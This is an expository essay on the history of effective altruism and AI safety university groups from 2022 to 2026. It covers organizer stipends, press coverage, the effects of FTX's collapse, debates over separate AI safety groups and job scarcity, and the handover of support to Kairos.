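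She had anticipated most of the objections. She thought organizers who did not share the foundation's goals were more likely to leave suddenly or use the group for something else. But she had also heard many anecdotes about low pay putting off promising people. She preferred to explain decisions that might look unusual rather than avoid good ones for fear of social disapproval. She expected AI safety groups to have less trouble with appearances, since people associate the field with the well-paid technology sector.

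A year later, Banerjee reported that he had received "an outrageous amount of money" to run Columbia's group, but did not give the figure. He wrote that students ran all the other clubs unpaid, and he was sure that the campus newspaper would attack EA if it found out. The money had not made him take the role more seriously. He doubted that it made other organizers work much longer, since most of them came from wealthy families. He wanted Open Philanthropy to pay only those in need. Failing that, he suggested about $15 an hour if its survey of organizers showed that pay helped somewhat, and no pay if it showed little or no effect.

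Jessica McCurdy, who then led CEA's university groups team, replied that CEA had made its own stipends opt-in. It also held back part of the money until the end of the semester to check that organizers had met its requirements. She sympathized with paying according to need but said need was hard to track. In college she had worked several part-time jobs, and a stipend had let her spend that time on her group. She turned it down in her last semester, when she no longer needed it. Her experience and Banerjee's are compatible, because pay frees up time mainly for students who would otherwise have to earn money elsewhere.

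### The Washington Post's figures

Banerjee feared a story in the campus newspaper. The month before, the *Washington Post* had published one, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). According to the article, an undergraduate leader on Open Philanthropy's fellowship could earn up to $80,000 a year and get another $14,500 towards health insurance, while the group's expenses could add as much as $100,000 more. The foundation had also spent "nearly half a billion dollars" on developing people to work against rogue AI.

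Aaron Gertler responded for Open Philanthropy in *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, a forum discussion started by Lizka (2023). He said the half billion dollars was roughly the foundation's total spending on AI over eight years, and that less than 5% of it, which would be up to about $25 million, had gone to student groups, courses and the like. The $80,000 was a full-time rate, which a student might get for taking a year off to organize in an expensive city, and most grants were much smaller.

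Nearly all groups also spent far less than $100,000. As a typical budget, Gertler gave one American organizer's figures:

| Expense | Approximate yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Food at events | $2,800 |
| Books and other reading | $1,500 |
| Digital services | $200 |
| Annual retreat | $3,000 |
| Total | $7,500 |

Gertler chose the example, but other figures are consistent with it. On its 2025 funding page, Open Philanthropy said that groups commonly requested $2,000 to $10,000 a year for expenses. Open Philanthropy (2024) also reported giving about $5.9 million to members of its organizer fellowship between 2022 and April 2024, across more than 100 universities and cities. That averages less than $60,000 per location over about two years. The article's figures were accurate, but they were maximums, so readers could learn little from them about an ordinary group. The article was also the sort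 of publicity Rosenfeld had feared, because he thought a single misstep by one funder could make headlines.

### The end of undergraduate stipends

Open Philanthropy announced in December 2024 that it would stop accepting new applications for undergraduate stipends, whatever the group's subject. It would still pay for food, retreats and other expenses at AI safety groups, while CEA took over the funding of EA groups. CEA said it would not pay part-time organizers for the time being, but might later.

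Open Philanthropy had surveyed the organizers it funded, who reported that stipends, on average, increased their motivation, hours and effectiveness. Some said they could not have organized without the money. The foundation called these effects substantive but not enormous. The organizers also reported that other students often had a mildly or moderately negative view of the stipends, or said that they themselves were reluctant to mention them. The foundation did not publish figures. All of this evidence came from people who had received the money, but it is still better than the anecdotes of 2022, and it counts against Banerjee's guess that pay made little difference to hours.

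By Banerjee's own test, this result was a reason to lower organizers' pay rather than end it. Open Philanthropy ended it mainly because of how it looked. Organizers already had to discuss unusual ideas, and the foundation didn't want them to have to defend their pay as well. It cited Rosenfeld's account of how often he had to answer questions about spending. Rosenfeld, who had thought most of the spending was probably justified, was by then working at the foundation. The decision also went against Zabel's preference for explaining unusual choices, and it applied to AI safety groups, where she had expected pay to cause less trouble.

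In the comments on CEA's post, an organizer who ran a group alone wrote that a grant was the main thing that allowed them to start it. Another commenter cited a survey of 10,000 British students in which 56% of full-time undergraduates had paid jobs, averaging 14.5 hours a week. A third suspected that most applicants wanted a reward for their work but could have managed without one.

In January 2025 Open Philanthropy clarified that graduate students could still receive stipends, because paying them was less unusual and their time was on average more valuable. Kairos kept stipends limited to graduate students when it took over funding AI safety groups (*Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, 2025). *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) still listed stipends only for graduate students.

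Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought ending the stipends was a mistake. He argued that if paying organizers was cost-effective, refusing to pay them to look frugal wasted money. Organizers would also have more to explain to a curious student. Instead of saying they were paid because it was cost-effective, they would have to say that the club's principles favoured paying them but the funder had stopped because people found it weird. Habryka thought people respect those who stick to their principles, and that compromising principles for the sake of reputation usually makes the reputation worse.

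One commenter called this circular, since Open Philanthropy could count students' reactions as a downside and still be choosing what it thought did the most good. Habryka replied that the students likely to object were the people the club hoped to teach about cost-effectiveness, and that assuming they wouldn't understand was a bad way to begin. Another commenter answered that an organizer's main job is to interest other students in altruism, so pay that makes the appeal less convincing undermines that job. This is the stronger reply, but it depends on how many students the stipends put off, and Open Philanthropy had asked only the organizers.

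A commenter on the announcement suggested keeping stipends for students in financial need and capping them at the usual wage for campus jobs. Open Philanthropy's rate for American undergraduates was by then $21 to $27 an hour. The commenter thought records such as financial aid awards would be an imperfect but workable test of need, which would partly solve the problem McCurdy had raised.

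## Separate AI safety groups and the changes after FTX

A student group devoted only to AI safety avoids some of the problems that critics found in EA groups. Its members don't need a view on global poverty or farm animals, and they know the group's purpose when they sign up, so organizers don't have to lead them from charity to AI over eight weeks. Organizers at Stanford and Harvard had started such groups by spring 2022, months before FTX collapsed. These groups raised other disputes, mainly over whether members could find jobs and whether the groups would train people who went on to make AI more powerful.

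### The case for leaving EA out

When Bergal and Zabel announced Open Philanthropy's organizer fellowship in August 2022, Zabel argued that concern about AI did not depend on EA. Most people working on longtermist projects had reached them through EA-style philosophy, so they tended to teach others the same way. She thought that if they had first encountered a convincing case about AI risk, most would have gone straight to the relevant groups and talked about AI instead of recruiting through EA. She said many people already think human extinction would be terrible and worth preventing, "no fancy philosophy needed", and pointed to the fantasy and science fiction in which characters try to prevent it.

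She also thought that paying organizers would look less odd in an AI safety group because, unlike an EA group, it doesn't imply that its money is going to the best possible use. Students therefore have more reason to object when an EA group pays its organizers well.

Stanford's EA organizers had practical reasons for splitting off an AI group. In *The Tree of Life* (2022), Mukobi wrote that emails advertising an AI speaker had brought students the organizers had never met to their Monday dinners. Some of these students had heard of the intro fellowship and decided not to apply. Some people also felt that the EA group was only about AI and had no space for other causes. A separate group could reach students who disliked EA, and the EA group could go back to asking which causes mattered most.

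Mukobi's plan was still a funnel, in which the new group would invite students through university-wide mailing lists, offer free food and books at an introductory session, run a reading group, and meet regularly one-to-one with the most promising students until they had jobs. Mukobi wanted to measure success mainly by the number of students whose careers the group had changed, but thought maximizing this number alone would be a bad strategy. Hawking's worry about organizers pursuing a target therefore applies here too. By June 2023 the group had departed from parts of the plan.

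The strongest figures in favour of separate groups come from an organizer who had run Stanford's EA group and then helped set up MIT's AI safety group. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), this organizer reported that AI safety programmes at MIT had received about five times as many applications as EA programmes after similar amounts of outreach. Around two dozen students who had done well in international competitions or had significant research experience took part in the AI programmes, but very few such students took part in the EA ones. Professors and graduate students were also more interested.

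The organizer admitted that the groups were too new to show whether this early interest would lead to useful careers. The comparison also depended on the assumption that reducing the risk from AI is probably the most effective way to do good, so it gives people who doubt this no reason to prefer AI groups. In the organizer's experience, AI safety groups had emphasized careful reasoning less, and it felt slightly unnatural to bring up there. A group that has already chosen its cause can't be accused of pretending the choice is still open, but its members may get less practice in questioning it.

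### Whether AI safety should have its own movement

In an August 2023 reply to Banerjee, MacAskill argued that AI safety as a whole, not just its student groups, should separate from EA because it was now large enough to have its own movement. People had worked on global health and farm animal welfare in movements independent of EA, whereas AI safety had largely developed within it. He feared that AI safety would end up "eating EA". He thought EA would still be valuable if AI progress slowed, if AI safety attracted so much attention that it was no longer neglected, or if the case for it turned out to be wrong in important ways.

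One commenter, who had come to prioritize AI safety through EA's principles, thought separation would cut the movement off from a conclusion its members had reached by its own method. The commenter saw EA's early recognition of the problem as evidence that the method worked, and wanted to stop AI safety from taking over by putting more effort into teaching the principles.

This is a good reason not to push AI work out of EA, but MacAskill had not asked people to choose between the two. Commenters who imagined a separate movement described conferences and student groups whose members would at first overlap heavily with EA's. The first commenter opposed diverting more money from EA community building, which they thought already had too little. Others worried that people with different priorities would stop talking to each other. One commenter suggested that AI safety might not need a movement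 at all, since global health mostly manages without one and may suffer less groupthink as a result.

### Too few jobs, and the wrong jobs

In 2022 a forum user argued that student clubs were a poor fit for AI safety because fewer than 1% of their members could get jobs in it. Recent hiring rounds for technical researchers at Anthropic and at Redwood Research, a smaller AI safety organization, had drawn about 100 applicants for each place. The user thought organizers should stop building communities around the subject and instead recruit suitable people for central training programmes.

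Commenters disputed the inference. One pointed out that the advertisements set almost no firm requirements, so many unqualified people applied. General AI clubs thrive even though good AI jobs are hard to get, and the useful question was how much harder safety jobs were to get. A one in a hundred chance in a single hiring round also understates a person's chance of ever finding work, because people can apply to several employers and improve between attempts. The user agreed that most applicants were underqualified and that employers might hire more people if applicants were better qualified. That supports training more people, but not necessarily through clubs, which spend much of their time on other things.

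Places were still scarce in 2026, when Kairos, a nonprofit that now supports AI safety student groups, reported that its research training programme had received 6,000 applications for a round in which it expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos also thought the field's biggest shortage was now of generalists who could run projects, so a club whose members don't all become researchers may be more useful than it seemed in 2022.

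Josh Clymer, who handled marketing for Columbia's EA group, thought the clubs were offering students the wrong thing. One of his posters invited people to scan a code and talk about AI. Students applied, but not the talented machine-learning students he wanted. He urged organizers to imitate a machine-learning club at Berkeley, where about 50 students each worked 15 hours a week on projects and courses. The club paid nobody, including its organizers, and accepted about 7% of applicants. Ambitious students joined to improve their skills and work with others like themselves.

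Organizers at Oxford already ran research projects, but only for students who had finished the AGISF reading course. Machine-learning students were so keen on research experience that, without this requirement, the group might mostly have trained people interested in capabilities (making AI more powerful). Clymer suggested a technical training course instead, where organizers could see who cared about safety.

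The University of Southern California's group had tried something similar, combining AGISF with a more technical course. In a comment on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), one of the group's founders thought students had preferred the technical material, especially the coding assignments. But many members still weren't convinced that advanced AI threatened human survival, so the founder planned to add more discussion of the argument. A technical pitch puts less pressure on students to agree, but it also makes the group more likely to train people who don't share its purpose.

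Nobody had good data on how often members went into capabilities work. The organizer who had compared applications at MIT guessed that AI safety groups produced about one capabilities researcher for every 20 safety researchers. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, one person expected the proportion to be higher than one in ten. Two other commenters knew people who had become interested in safety and then taken or applied for capabilities jobs, some of them because they couldn't find safety work. If that is common, the shortage of safety jobs makes the groups less useful and also more likely to produce capabilities researchers.

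### Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022

The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) began in spring 2022 as a weekly meeting where about 15 Harvard and MIT students had dinner, read a paper in silence and then discussed it. Organizers had spent the previous semester handing out *The Precipice* and running reading groups and dinners on threats to humanity's survival. HAIST's founder credited this outreach with much of the group's success, so the early group does not show how well recruiting through AI alone would have worked.

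That autumn HAIST and a sister group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), grew very quickly. According to the *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, organizers advertised on the mailing lists of advanced computer science and mathematics courses and asked well-connected students to message their friends. They presented alignment mainly as a set of interesting technical problems that were also extremely important.

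HAIST had an office where students could work, socialize and hold meetings. All but one of the facilitators had done research on the subject they taught, and most were PhD students. The organizers lengthened AGISF's meetings to two hours so that students could do the reading there, and thought this greatly improved the discussion. If a group that met early in the week got little out of a reading, the organizers tried to replace it before the later groups met.

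More than 230 people applied for the introductory course. About 130 of them (at most 57%) enrolled in 13 weekly groups, and about 60 (about 46% of those enrolled) were still attending when the organizers wrote their review. Two small courses on AI governance kept 14 of their 15 participants. These retention rates can't be compared with the estimate that 2–10% of students stay engaged after an EA intro fellowship, because that estimate covers engagement after the course ends.

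The groups also ran two retreats, which 85 different people attended, including facilitators, research mentors and guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, so fewer than 85 were new students. The organizers thought the retreats had been unusually effective, because several participants at each said they were now much more likely to pursue a career in AI safety. Banerjee distrusted this kind of evidence. When tlevin later withdrew his case for retreats, he cited HAIST's success as one reason, but HAIST had used retreats as well as regular campus work.

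The organizers acknowledged several problems. Many more students dropped out at MIT, possibly because MAIA had no office, started later, attracted fewer groups of friends, or offered reading groups to students who disliked them. The organizers spent so much time on beginners that MAIA neglected advanced meetings until late in the term. A programme that paired 20 students with research mentors started only in late October, so most of the students did little research. Many students' favourite topic was interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, but it was covered in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many participants had left.

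More than a dozen organizers each spent over ten hours a week on this work, and several worked nearly full-time. They acknowledged that smaller groups couldn't match that effort. In March 2023 The Harvard Crimson reported that HAIST had grown to 35 Harvard and MIT students, with about 50 more in its fellowship.

### How much changed because of FTX

Some changes that people associate with FTX's collapse in November 2022 had begun before it. In mid-2022 CEA stopped funding organizers at top universities because it was trying to support too many kinds of group at once. When it surveyed full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford, they rated its help at 4.2 out of 7 on average and help from others at 5.1. The Stanford and Harvard AI safety groups and Open Philanthropy's offer to fund more like them also came before the collapse.

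FTX's collapse most clearly affected funding. CEA (2023) said it had raised its bar for the organizers it supported "due to the decrease in funding in the space", and that it was turning away some it would ideally have helped. It did not single out FTX, but the loss of the Future Fund was an obvious part of that decrease. The programmes did not shrink. CEA accepted 103 organizers from 130 applications (79%) for spring 2023 and 111 from 147 (76%) for the autumn.

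In late 2023 CEA merged its programmes for new and established groups to save on overhead. It also stopped guaranteeing stipends to organizers of new groups because it thought the money could do more good elsewhere (CEA 2024). Scarcer funding may have influenced that judgement, but CEA didn't present the change as a response to criticism of paid organizers.

Damage to EA's reputation is harder to measure. In *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?* (Leong, 2024), a Dutch organizer reported that about 291 students completed EA intro fellowships at university groups in the Netherlands in 2022, but only about 212 did in 2023, a fall of 27%. Local organizers told him that students were far less interested in EA programmes but very interested in AI safety ones.

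FTX may have put some of these students off, but there are other explanations. ChatGPT appeared less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so a new interest in AI could have drawn students away from EA at about the same time. Leong thought groups in Sydney were struggling largely because fewer students came to campus after the pandemic. 2022 was also an unusual baseline. Broader Dutch figures, which include national and online courses, rose from 45 completions in 2021 to 402 in 2022, then fell to 298 in 2023 and 190 in 2024, still about four times the 2021 number.

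The MIT organizer who favoured AI groups had expected FTX to do more damage among students at top universities than it did. Most students saw the collapse as a story about cryptocurrency, and the organizer cited a Rethink Priorities survey in which only 20% of people who had heard of EA had also heard of FTX. The collapse could still affect students indirectly, through friends or newspapers.

An organizer who replied to Leong in May 2026 had talked to about 200 people at a clubs fair. One of them had come to accuse EA of helping rich people feel good while they did harm. More seriously, another club pulled out of a joint event after its members raised concerns about EA. The organizer suspected that FTX was partly to blame, but the person at the fair hadn't mentioned FTX and the other club hadn't explained its concerns.

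### The groups by 2026

EA and AI safety groups now get their support from different organizations. CEA had begun mentoring AI safety organizers at their request, but it wanted to concentrate on groups that taught EA's principles, so in August 2024 it turned this work into an independent nonprofit, Kairos. That December, Open Philanthropy handed the funding of EA groups back to CEA. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, explained that student groups took a lot of attention to fund well and that CEA was in closer contact with them. He said the foundation still thought highly of the groups.

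In July 2025 Open Philanthropy also handed responsibility for supporting most AI safety groups to Kairos, saying that organizers had benefited from more active support than it could give. Kairos combined funding and mentoring in its Pathfinder Fellowship and kept grants at similar levels. For groups that were not legal entities, it replaced payments into organizers' bank accounts with cards that had spending limits. This made spending easier to track and partly addressed the earlier concern about giving students large sums with little oversight.

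This resembles the separation MacAskill had proposed, but much of the money still comes from the same source. In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million in funding over two years from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, for all its programmes. Kairos said Pathfinder had grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. The lower figure must refer to its early days, because the first round Kairos ran independently, in autumn 2024, had already accepted 35 organizers from 31 groups.

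Kairos also identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after joining one of its programmes. An AI agent searched for them and staff checked each case. The total includes people from Kairos's research training programme, so it doesn't show how many came through the student groups. Some would have found these jobs anyway.

Its most promising participants now seemed to start useful work within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years Kairos had once expected. Some had dropped out of university to do it. Kairos treats this speed as a reason to invest more in students. Critics who thought retreats and fellowships rushed students into conclusions would want to know how these students had reached theirs.

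Many universities still have no separate AI safety group. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative (2026), which Kairos funds to find students who could start them, counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Some existing groups are now large. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) reports more than 300 active members, though it doesn't define "active", and 43 papers by members and alumni. It has moved some way towards Clymer's model, since anyone can apply for its introductory course but full members must pass an application with a technical part. Full members get free computing power and an office that is open 24 hours a day, which MAIA lacked in 2022. Georgia Tech promotes its student group on the university website and lists Anthropic, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute among the places where the group's alumni work.

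EA groups have recovered somewhat. Li and colleagues reported that engagement with most of CEA's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024 and then grew in 2025. Intro fellowship graduates rose from about 650 to about 700 at the groups in CEA's larger support programme, and from 113 to 235 at its pilot universities. CEA was also supporting more groups, so some of this growth came from counting more universities. CEA said Stanford EA was among the groups it had revived. Stanford's organizers had split off their AI group partly to give the EA group more room for other causes, but the EA group evidently weakened anyway.

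MacAskill wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that AI safety groups were "often displacing EA groups" on campuses. He still worried about protecting EA's other causes from AI, but he now also wanted EA to make AI a major focus by taking up questions that AI safety had neglected, such as the welfare of AI systems and the danger that a few people could use AI to seize power. He thought AI safety groups should cover these subjects too.
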